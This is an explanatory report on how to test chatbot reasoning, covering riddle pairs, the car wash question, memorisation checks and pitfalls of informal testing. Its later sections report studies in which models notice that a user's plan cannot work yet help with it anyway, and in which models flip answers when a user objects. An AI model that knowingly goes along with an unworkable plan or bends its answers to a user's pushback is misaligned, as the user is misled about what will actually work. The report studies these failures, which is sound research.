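A chatbot that ignored the question and recited a stock answer would look perfectly steady under surface changes. Matched pairs catch this. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made 30 of them from riddles on the internet. They removed the trick from each riddle and kept the style. Their opening example is a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. How is that possible? His horse's name is Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and no trick is needed, because three days after Friday is Monday. (The version they actually tested has him arrive on Sunday and stay one night.)

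They asked nine models each of the 60 questions ten times, starting a fresh conversation every time, and requested one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also tested 100 adults at Princeton University, who each answered three genuine and three altered riddles on paper with no time limit. The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while the adults got 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right.

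Models and people also tended to make opposite mistakes. Looking for a trick was behind 90.8% of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, while taking the riddle literally was behind 57.6% of people's wrong answers to genuine ones.

High scores on the genuine riddles could come from memory, so Fascendini and colleagues checked for memorization. They gave each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle's words and told it to continue the text exactly. A model that reproduces the rest almost word for word has very probably seen the riddle before. The last column of the table shows how many of the 30 riddles each model could complete this way.

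| Solver | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Riddles completed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
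| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

Models that remembered more riddles also solved more of the genuine ones, but this alone proves little, since a more capable model may both remember more and reason better. Comparing individual riddles gives stronger evidence. For each standard deviation increase in how well a model remembered a riddle, its odds of solving that riddle rose by 43% and its odds of solving the altered version fell by 24%.

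But remembering riddles doesn't always stop a model from solving altered versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved 86% of the altered ones, more than people did. The other eight models didn't handle the change well, so the average for models understates Gemini's performance.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, but the models had memorized many of the riddles. Someone who has heard the cowboy riddle ten times might also blurt out that the horse's name is Sunday. The results show that the models did worse than people who were new to the riddles, but not how they compare with people who had memorized them too.

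### When the answer key is too narrow

Before testing, Fascendini and colleagues registered a plan to accept one answer per question. They expected a genuine riddle to have only an inventive answer and an altered riddle only a literal one. But some responses contained other valid answers. In one riddle, three girls share an umbrella and none of them gets wet. The answer in the key was that it isn't raining, but a big umbrella would also explain it. In another, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, sleeps, and leaves on Sunday. His horse could be named Sunday, but he could also have arrived just after midnight and left that morning.

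They therefore accepted other answers that solved the problem logically, and reported the results under both answer keys. The main finding held under both keys, but the wider one raised people's score on genuine riddles from 36.7% to 50.5%, so nearly 14 points depended on the choice of key.

A wide answer key can also give credit for the mistake a question was meant to catch. For the altered cowboy question, it accepts the answer that the horse's name is Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday, which is logically possible but relies on a needless trick. A team can avoid choosing between a wide and a narrow key by rewording the question so that only one answer works. The question could say that the cowboy arrived on Sunday and stayed one night, then ask what day he left. Replacing "How is this possible?" with "What day did he leave town?" isn't enough if the question already states the day.

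Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) ran into the same difficulty in *PHANTOM RECALL*. They took 25 well-known puzzles and wrote 149 variants that kept the general form but changed the answer. When a model gave an unintended answer that was logically valid, they reworded the puzzle. They also rewrote 43 open questions so that fewer answers were possible.

Some of the variants make the puzzle trivial. In one, the solver has to measure out four litres with jugs, but one jug already holds four litres. No pouring is needed, but a model answered that it takes one pour. Another variant changes a puzzle about three ants that start at the corners of a triangle and walk along its edges. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random, and the chance of a collision is 3/4, because they avoid one only when all three go the same way. In the variant, all the ants go clockwise, so they can't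 collide, but models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this phantom recall, when a model confidently reproduces a remembered solution that no longer fits.

Of the six commercial models, OpenAI's o3 did best, getting 89 of the 149 variants right (60%). Gemini 2.5 Pro got 87, Claude Sonnet 4 got 81, and GPT-4o came last with 44. The best of five small open models, Qwen 2.5, got 74. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that leading models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles and that people did better than the models on the variants, but they give no figures for either claim, so it is hard to tell how much the models' scores dropped.

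Some of the failures are also due to flawed questions. In the ant variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and a reader could easily take this for a slip. In another variant, a condemned man must choose between a room full of raging fires in fireplaces, a room of trained shooters, and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the original, the lions have gone three years without food and are dead. The models' answers described the lions in the variant as dead or harmless too, which is a clear case of phantom recall. But the official answer is the room with the fires, presumably because they are in fireplaces, and it isn't obvious that a sensible person would agree. Fascendini and colleagues altered the same riddle more carefully, by putting nothing behind the first door.

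### Would reasoning mode close the gap?

The main limitation of *The Riddle Riddle* is that it tested its models with reasoning mode off. Fascendini and colleagues switched it off for Qwen because the responses took too long, and left the other models at their default settings. They state that none of the nine models used it. But Qwen's default had it on, and if Gemini 3.1 Pro's did too, that might help explain why Gemini did so much better than the rest. Either way, we can't assume that a chatbot with reasoning mode on would fail half of the altered riddles.

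The results of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest that reasoning mode helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. They compared a "thinking" model, o3, which scored 60%, with a "non-thinking" model, GPT-4o, which scored 30%. Because these are different models, other improvements may account for part of the difference. o3 also still missed two variants in five, though errors in the answer key may explain some of those misses.

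More recent evidence is more favourable to the models but doesn't quite answer the question. The disguises used by Golikov and colleagues barely hurt the best models' performance. However, the disguises left every answer unchanged, so a model that remembered the original contest problem could still have benefited. In Studdiford and Lupyan's soup-and-stove scenarios, where the relevant fact does change, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did much better than people. The cleanest test would give the same altered riddles to the same model with reasoning mode on and off. A student team could run this test in an afternoon if it wrote some new riddles.

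### Adding steps

A chatbot may remember the answer to a short puzzle but is less likely to remember the answer to every longer version of it. A team can see whether the chatbot has a method that keeps working by giving it versions that take three steps, then six, then nine. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple, used this approach, and Shehu and colleagues cite it for the idea that models become unreliable as problems get more complex.

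One of Apple's puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver must first move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, then move the largest, then put the others back on top. The number of moves is therefore $T(n) = 2T(n-1) + 1$, or $2^n - 1$. Three disks take 7 moves, seven take 127 and ten take 1,023. The models did well with a few disks, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more.

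In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen blamed the test. Listing every move of a large puzzle can take more text than a model is allowed to produce, so a model could know the method and still fail. Lawsen also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles were impossible. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three, so a model shouldn't get a zero for failing to solve those puzzles.

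The complaint about impossible puzzles is correct, but the one about length explains only part of the result. Apple allowed some models 64,000 tokens. At roughly ten tokens a move, a ten-disk puzzle needs only about 10,000, yet the models were already failing at around ten disks. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, but this is weak evidence of reasoning because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

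A solver's accuracy can collapse suddenly even if its method stays the same, because longer puzzles give it more chances to slip. Suppose a solver gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and one wrong move spoils the answer. It will solve three disks 99% of the time, seven disks 88% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time ($0.999^{1023} \approx 0.36$) and 13 disks almost never. A team that adds steps should therefore note where the first mistake occurs, as well as whether the final answer is right.

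The team should also make sure that extra steps add work. The students' robot moves forward one tile and turns right at each step, so it returns to its starting point every four steps and is in the same place after 103 steps as after three. Lists of four, eight and twelve varied instructions would be a better test. The team should first solve every length itself, which would also have revealed the impossible river crossings.

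### Why a published question loses its value

Once a question and its answer are online, a chatbot may have been trained on them or may find them through web search, so a correct answer is much weaker evidence of reasoning. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, by Mitchell, describes how François Chollet, who created the ARC grid puzzles, published 800 of his 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 private for this reason. The altered riddles now have the same problem, since Fascendini and colleagues printed all 30 pairs with their answers. A future model might solve them because it has learned to spot missing tricks or just because it has learned these 30 questions.

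A wrong answer to a published puzzle is more informative than a right one. If a chatbot fails despite having had ample chance to see the solution, the failure is, if anything, more striking. Published puzzles are also useful for writing new questions, because a chatbot that knows the original may repeat its answer when given a carefully altered version.

A small team can adapt the memory check from the riddle study. It pastes in about the first 40% of a question, asks the chatbot to continue it word for word, and checks whether the reply matches the original. Fascendini and colleagues chose 40% after trying other lengths. With 20%, there was often too little text to identify the riddle, and with 60%, little remained except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?" The team should turn web search off first so that the chatbot can't look up the question.

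The team should replace any question the chatbot completes, but a question it doesn't complete may still be contaminated. Qwen reproduced only one riddle nearly word for word but closely paraphrased many others, and GPT-5.4 at first refused to continue four of the riddles. The check also can't detect what Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, in which a model pieces an answer together from similar questions. Searching the web for the question's central idea, as well as its exact words, will find some of these similar questions.

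The safest course is to write the questions shortly before the test and keep them offline until it is over. A team that wants to repeat the test later can write twice as many questions as it needs, publish half with the results, and hold back the rest. The held-back questions are safest to use on a chatbot that has never been given them, because some companies may train on their users' conversations.

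## What did the car wash question show once it was tested properly?

On 15 February 2026, Kévin, a user of the social network Mastodon, posted a question he had put to four chatbots. He wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all said "walk". The correct answer is "drive", because the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned.

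Within months, researchers had put the question to dozens of models and 10,000 people. They had also written versions in which walking is the right answer. These versions mattered most because they cast doubt on some of the right answers as well as the wrong ones.

### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

The first large test came four days after the post, from Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models through a single service. For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) sent the original question to 53 models with no added instructions. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. Wunderlich explains in *About the AI Roundtable* that people sharing screenshots got different results from the same question, perhaps because of their settings or the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.

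On a single run, 11 of the 53 models answered "drive". Wunderlich then ran the question ten more times on each model. Only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the small, older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 33 were wrong every time.

In the ten-run test, the models gave 106 correct answers out of 530, or 20%, almost the same as the 21% on the first run. One run per model therefore gave a good estimate for the whole group but a poor one for some individual models. For example, GPT-5 passed the first time and then got seven out of ten, while GLM-4.7 got six out of ten after failing the first time.

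Two of the 11 models that passed the first run, Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro, gave an irrelevant reason for driving. They argued that walking burns calories, that producing food to replace them uses energy, and that walking 50 metres therefore pollutes more than driving. On the ten later runs, Sonar repeated this argument but recommended walking every time.

For comparison, a company called Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". That beats 46 of the 53 models, not 48 as Wunderlich writes, because seven models in Wunderlich's table scored eight or more out of ten. This error hardly matters, but Opper's commercial interest matters a little more, because the article recommends giving models better context and Opper sells tools for that. There is no particular reason to doubt the counts, and Opper offers the full data for download. But Wunderlich used each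 provider's default settings, so the results may not match what a chatbot's users would see with reasoning mode on.

### Is the question ambiguous?

The question never states where the car is. If the owner has already left it at the car wash, walking is the right answer. More than a quarter of the people chose "walk", perhaps because many of them read the question this way. Some may instead have read quickly and stopped thinking at "50 meters". Random clicking is a less likely explanation, because 57% of people would have had to click at random to produce all the "walk" answers.

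*The Car Wash Test*, an online essay, defends the question with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. If a speaker mentions nothing unusual, the listener should assume the ordinary case, which here means that the car works and is with its owner. This is a reasonable account of how people talk, and it makes "drive" the best answer, though "walk" is still possible.

The models' explanations also suggest that ambiguity was not the main problem. Wunderlich found that nearly all the wrong answers recommended walking because it was quick, saved fuel or helped the environment, reasons that have nothing to do with where the car is. One exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. That makes sense only if the car is already there.

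Jo's experiment gives more direct evidence. In one condition, Jo removed the ambiguity by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home with her Honda Civic in the driveway. The model answered "drive" on 6 of 20 runs, compared with none without the extra facts. The facts helped, but the model still failed on most runs.

### Two ways to arrive at "drive"

Testers usually score the car wash question by counting "drive" as a success. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Model Says Walk* that this gives models too much credit. A model might answer "drive" because it has taken into account that the car must be at the car wash, or because it has learned that driving is the safe answer whenever somebody asks whether to walk or drive. Both kinds of model get the question right, and repeating it can't distinguish them.

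The two models' answers would differ if the user were going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The user wouldn't need the car, so walking would be the sensible choice. The first model would switch to "walk", but the second would still answer "drive". This applies the logic of the soup on the stove and the soup on the table to a requirement that the question leaves unstated.

Li and colleagues included a gift-card version of the car wash question in a set of 500 everyday questions, most of which involve a hidden requirement. For example, the nearest shop may not offer the service, or the object may be too heavy to carry. When the requirement applied, 14 models averaged 84% correct. They scored 61.5% when something had to be at the destination, as the car must be at the car wash, and 82% to 93% on the other kinds of requirement.

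The gift-card question is a good illustration but a poor matched pair, because several details change at once. In the first version the user wants a clean car before a road trip, and in the second the user wants a present for a friend's birthday. When Li and colleagues checked 100 such pairs from the set, only four met their standard for a minimal change. They therefore used the 500 questions to see how common the failure was, and designed two other experiments to test whether models respond to the requirement itself.

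### Moving the car wash further away

In the first of these experiments, they varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They used seven openly downloadable models, which researchers can run on their own computers to read the probability of each possible next word. They placed a marker for the final answer right after the question and calculated a score:

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

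A positive score favours walking and a negative score favours driving. The comparison question was about going to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

A model that takes into account that the car has to be there should have a negative score for the car wash at every distance. In six of the seven models, the score started out positive and fell as the distance grew, much as it did for the coffee shop. Qwen3-32B was typical. At 10 metres, it scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, which means it still gave "walk" about 130 times the probability of "drive" for the car wash. Its score first turned negative, favouring driving, at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash.

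Li and colleagues conclude that the hidden requirement influences the decision but does not determine it. The goal of washing the car shifted all the models towards driving, so they had not entirely missed the point of the errand. But in the six that failed, the short distance had a stronger effect than that goal.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues don't credit it with understanding, because its score also fell with distance and it favoured walking only weakly even when the errand was coffee. That is a little harsh, since a person who knows the car has to be there might still feel surer about driving ten kilometres than ten metres. But other results support their suspicion. The same model answered "drive" in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs, and it got about half of the similar questions in the next experiment wrong.

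The distance experiment has two other weaknesses. Li and colleagues read the scores before the model could write out any reasoning, so they measured something like a first reaction. They also repeated the experiment with a petrol station and a tyre shop, and the tyre question is doubtful. They count "drive" as the correct answer for a user with a flat tyre, but elsewhere they give driving on a flat tyre as an example of a plan that won't work.

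### One hundred matched pairs

The second experiment, CORE-100, uses 100 matched pairs and works on any model that can answer a question. In each pair, a small edit removes the hidden requirement and reverses the best answer. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. The two versions differ in length by at most two words.

Li and colleagues started with 141 candidate scenarios and had five people judge each version, with no one seeing both versions of the same scenario. They kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in each version and two other checkers agreed that only the intended fact had changed. The car wash question was apparently excluded. A scenario with the same code number is on the list of those that failed the checks even after a rewrite. The list doesn't show which check it failed, but this is another reason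 not to rely heavily on that one question.

Ten models then answered each version seven times by choosing between two options. One option is the cautious choice, which allows for the hidden requirement (driving, in the car wash question). Li and colleagues define a model's selectivity as

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

where $p_A$ is how often it makes the cautious choice when the requirement applies, and $p_R$ is how often it does so when the requirement has been removed. A model that always responds correctly scores 1. A model that always drives scores 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that always walks or flips a coin.

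Claude Opus 4.6 made the cautious choice every time the requirement applied, but also 18% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. GPT-5.4's selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The people who judged the questions scored 0.867. The table gives all ten models. The last two columns rank them first on only the questions where the requirement applies, then by selectivity.

| Model | Cautious when the requirement applies | Cautious when it doesn't | Selectivity | Rank on first column | Rank on selectivity |
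|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 2= | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 9 | 8 |
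| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 10 | 10 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | – | – |

Paired scoring moves Claude Opus 4.6 from first to fourth and DeepSeek R1 from fifth to second. These changes in rank are uncertain because the planned statistical tests did not compare models with each other. Allowing for the margin of error, selectivity is 0.74 to 0.89 for Opus and 0.82 to 0.92 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so these ranges overlap.

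The firmer result is that all ten models applied requirements that were not there more often than they missed real ones. A test with only the original kind of question would therefore give every model too high a score. Opus would score 100% on that test but averages 91% over both versions of the questions, and GPT-5.4 would score 92% but averages about 80%.

The figure for people is probably too high, because Li and colleagues used the same judgements to decide which questions to keep. People also rated the versions without the requirement less natural, averaging 3.3 to 3.6 out of 5 compared with 4.0 to 4.2 for the originals, so some of the models' excess caution may be a reaction to slightly odd wording.

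Selectivity also counts the two mistakes equally, although one is often worse in practice. Someone who walks to the car wash to get the car cleaned has wasted the trip, while someone who drives there for a gift card has wasted a little petrol. A company might sensibly prefer a chatbot that leans towards the less serious mistake, but selectivity measures only whether the chatbot took the relevant fact into account.

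### The car wash problem within the hundred pairs

In 16 of the 100 pairs, the hidden requirement is that something must be at the destination. The models still tended to make the original mistake on these pairs. On average they made the cautious choice 73% of the time when it was needed, compared with 92% to almost 100% for the other kinds of requirement. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

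Li and colleagues' claim that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem is true of GPT-5.4, which made the right choice on 47% of its runs with these questions. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96% of the time. Across the full set of pairs, nearly all of these four models' errors came from too much caution.

### Prompts that seemed to fix the failure

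InterviewMate, a product that coaches people through job interviews, had answered the car wash question correctly when ordinary chatbots did not. To find out why, Jo, an independent researcher, tested parts of the product's instructions separately on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jo ran each combination 20 times and changed the distance to the car wash to 100 metres.

The model scored 0% when given the question alone, and telling it to be an expert adviser made no difference. Adding STAR, an interview technique in which the speaker sets out the situation, task, action and result in that order, raised the score to 85%. Adding the user's profile as well raised it to 95%, and further background about the user raised it to 100%.

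Jo thinks the "task" step led the model to the correct answer. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct STAR runs, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. If Jo is right, the model already had the knowledge it needed but used it only when it had to write down the goal first.

The fix worked much less well in a more realistic setting. In a follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got 100 correct answers out of 100 with the short STAR prompt. When Jo put the same technique inside InterviewMate's full instructions, which were more than 60 lines long, the score was 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. Those instructions also told the model to lead with specifics. One reply began by advising the user to walk, then worked through the four steps and identified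 that the car had to be at the car wash.

Jo concludes that the model committed to an answer before reasoning. This fits that reply, but the long prompt differs from the short one in many ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of putting reasoning before the answer. Jo also didn't ask Sonnet 4.6 the question without STAR, so its perfect score may be partly due to it being a newer model.

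Neither of Jo's experiments included a version in which walking is the right answer, so it is unclear whether STAR helped the model notice the car or just made it more likely to answer "drive" whatever the errand. Li and colleagues tested similar prompts on their matched pairs, asking four models to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt gave a statistically reliable improvement, with breaking the goal into steps raising DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04.

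On the matched pairs, listing the conditions made GPT-5.4 apply absent requirements more often and barely changed how often it spotted real ones, so its selectivity fell by 0.04. Listing them had looked like a fix on the earlier set of 500 questions, where it raised the share that GPT-5.4 got right on all ten runs from 66% to 75%.

Li and colleagues take this as a warning about unpaired tests, but the explanation is probably more complicated. On the 500 questions, GPT-5.4 had improved both when the requirement applied and when it didn't, so excess caution can't explain that gain. The two sets also differ in wording, answer format and scoring, any of which may account for the conflict. Llama 4 Scout is a clearer case of a misleading total. The prompt raised its overall score from 51% to 58%, but lowered it from 67% to 57% on the questions with a hidden requirement, which the prompt was meant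 to help with.

One prompt seriously hurt DeepSeek R1's performance. It asked the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable, and then to check whether its answer would still work. The model began to behave as if the hidden requirement nearly always applied, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its score hardly changed on questions where the requirement did apply, so a test made up only of those questions would not have shown the drop.

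### Noticing the problem and carrying on

In July 2026, Wu, Xue and colleagues published *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, a study of a related failure, in which a model doesn't object to a plan that can't work. They wrote 1,145 requests for help with such plans, including refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station and carrying water in a slotted spoon, and filled them with numbers that could prompt a calculation. The right response is to object. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, objecting 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 objected 45.5% of the time, and eight models objected less than 30% of the time. The more numbers a request contained, the worse the models did.

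Wu and colleagues say they designed the set to expose weaknesses. They tried draft requests on a strong model, kept those it failed, and rewrote many of those it passed to hide the problem better. These figures are therefore not estimates of how often chatbots fail in ordinary use.

The more interesting finding is that models often noticed the problem and went along with the plan anyway. The reported rates of compliance after noticing were 86% for GLM-5.1 and 82% for Kimi K2, but these exclude all the cases in which the model noticed the problem and properly refused. Including those cases brings both rates down to about 56%, which is still high.

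Wu and colleagues then returned to cases where four of the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway. When asked about the underlying fact without the task, the models answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases. This supports Jo's view that the models have the knowledge but don't always use it. Similarly, in Wunderlich's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but then chose "walk".

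Wu and colleagues also found that a short instruction to check whether the task is feasible raised scores substantially. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that prompts helped very little. But every request in the set contains an impossible plan, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks. Until somebody tries the same instructions on matching requests that make sense, we can't tell whether they make models better at spotting impossible plans or just more likely to object.

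### What later models answer

Newer models do better on the original question, though not reliably. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Horrocks (2026) collected 89 single runs from ordinary chat products between March and May 2026, and 34 of them were wrong. The wording was slightly looser than the original because it said that the car was dirty and the car wash was 100 feet away, but not that the user wanted to wash the car.

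Reasoning mode helped most of the GPT models. With it off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all failed in exactly the same words, so Horrocks suspected that all four names shared one source of replies. With it on, all but GPT-5.4 passed. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in every mode. DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May. Horrocks credits an update, but with only one run on each date, the change could also be chance.

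Opper now runs a website where several models answer the same question, and some of its polls include later models. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 all chose "drive". In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, which uses the original wording, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose "drive", while GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 chose "walk". In a second Opper poll with the same title, GPT-5.5 chose "drive", and Claude Fable 5, which chose "drive" in the 50-meter poll, chose "walk".

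Most of these models came out after the puzzle had spread online, so contamination may explain their right answers. In the poll where Claude Fable 5 chose "drive", it called the question a classic trick question, so the puzzle was very likely in its training data. That makes its answer of "walk" in the other poll more surprising, though the wording was different and each poll was only a single run.

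## What goes wrong when people test chatbots informally?

Most people test a chatbot much less carefully than Li and colleagues did. They type a puzzle into whatever version is open, argue with the reply, and post a screenshot if the result is funny. Even a good question can produce a misleading result this way, because they may not know which model answered, may have steered it towards an answer, or may be sharing only the result that stood out.

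### Which model gave the answer?

A chatbot can run on different models under the same name, depending on the account, the settings and the date. In August 2026, free users of ChatGPT began to get GPT-5.6 Luna, while Plus and Pro users got GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). In October, free users moved to GPT-6 Luna and paying users to GPT-6 Sol, according to *OpenAI发布GPT-6* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技.

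The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* objected that free users no longer get access to OpenAI's best reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna is still better than the previous free model, GPT-5.5 Instant. Both statements are true, and OpenAI's figures suggest that when you test a chatbot can matter more than whether you pay for it. On financial, medical and legal questions, replies with factual errors were about 62% less common from Luna than from GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common from Sol. The gap between Luna and Sol may be wider on puzzles that need a lot of reasoning.

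Testers can easily get the reasoning mode wrong because the product may choose it for them. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, ChatGPT automatically chose which questions to send to the slower reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that OpenAI ended this for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan in December 2025. According to a news summary, *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), automatic switching had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. The George Mason students ran their tests in October, when ChatGPT still switched automatically, so a reasoning model may have answered a few of their ChatGPT questions and a faster model the rest. Since August 2026, free users have had to press a Think button to get deeper reasoning.

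Even a setting that the user chooses can change without notice. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 10 January 2026 the company accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned on the "Extended" setting, and restored it on 4 February. Paying users can also get a weaker model when they reach a usage limit. From March, their fallback was GPT-5.4 mini, which doesn't appear in the model menu.

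*Running Cognitive Evaluations on Large Language Models* (Ivanova, 2023) warns that tests run days apart on a commercial model may not be testing the same model. The release notes and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) show at least six changes to ChatGPT's everyday model between 22 January and 28 May 2026. Some brought in a new model, while others changed the existing model's style or hidden instructions. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March, it moved old conversations to newer models, so a student who reopened a GPT-5.1 conversation to finish a test would have been using a different model.

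A team can't prevent such changes, but it can stop them from spoiling a comparison. It should record the subscription plan, model name, reasoning setting and time of every run, and finish the test within a day or two. It should also alternate between chatbots, and between the two versions of a matched pair. If a team tests ChatGPT on Monday and Claude on Friday, an update on Wednesday can affect only Claude's results.

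### Search, memory and earlier questions

The team should switch web search off during a test and check the replies for citations in case it came back on. If the team tests a search product such as Perplexity, it should report the score as a result for the model and its sources together.

Memory has become harder to keep out of a test. Digital Applied's *ChatGPT ‘Dreaming V3’ Memory* (2026), a company blog post, describes a feature that OpenAI began to roll out in June. It automatically builds a memory of the user and replaces the old list of saved notes. In OpenAI's own evaluation, ChatGPT's recall of facts about users was 82.8%, up from 41.5% in 2024. Testers should turn memory off, or use a temporary chat if the product offers one, and should never discuss the questions with a chatbot they plan to test.

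Earlier questions in the same conversation can also affect an answer. If the first question is a trick, the model may answer the next one as if it were a trick too. Starting a new conversation for every question prevents this and takes little effort.

### The horse that could do arithmetic

In 1904, people in Germany hailed a horse called Clever Hans as the first thinking animal. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and seemed able to do sums, tell the time, recognise playing cards and name the composer of a piece of music. Sceptics suspected the trainer of signalling, but Hans could perform when the trainer was away, and an official study that year declared the abilities genuine. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation in 1907 with simple controls. Hans failed when the questioner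 didn't know the answer, and also when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He had learned to keep tapping until a tiny change of expression told him to stop. The questioners didn't know they were giving this signal, and Pfungst couldn't fully suppress it even when he tried.

A tester's follow-up messages can give away the answer, even though a chatbot can't see the tester's face. Suppose a chatbot picks "walk" or "drive" at random and switches whenever someone asks, "Are you sure?" Its first answer is right about half the time. A tester who knows the answer and asks "Are you sure?" only after a wrong reply will end up with the right answer every time. The tester may believe that the chatbot worked it out with a little encouragement, just as Hans's admirers believed he had worked out his answers.

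Some of the George Mason students' follow-ups contained hints or corrections. Both of Pfungst's controls work for chatbots. The student who types the questions should not have seen the answer key, so they can't hint at the answers. The team should also write every message in advance, including the request for an explanation, and send the same messages whether the chatbot's answer looks right or wrong.

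### What happens when the user objects?

Testers often challenge an answer to see whether the chatbot really knows it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks. Those models are now old, and the figure doesn't show how many of the changes were corrections.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect in 11 recent models with about 760,000 trials. In each trial, a model received a question, an answer already given (usually its own), and one line from the user, then answered again. An otherwise identical control trial left out the user's line. This control matters because models sometimes change their answers even when no one objects. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on the longer arithmetic problems.

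One set of questions asked whether an action in a short story was morally wrong. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, four of the models changed their answer than in the control. In one column the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, and in the other the user mildly questioned the answer without giving an opinion.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User questions the answer |
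|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
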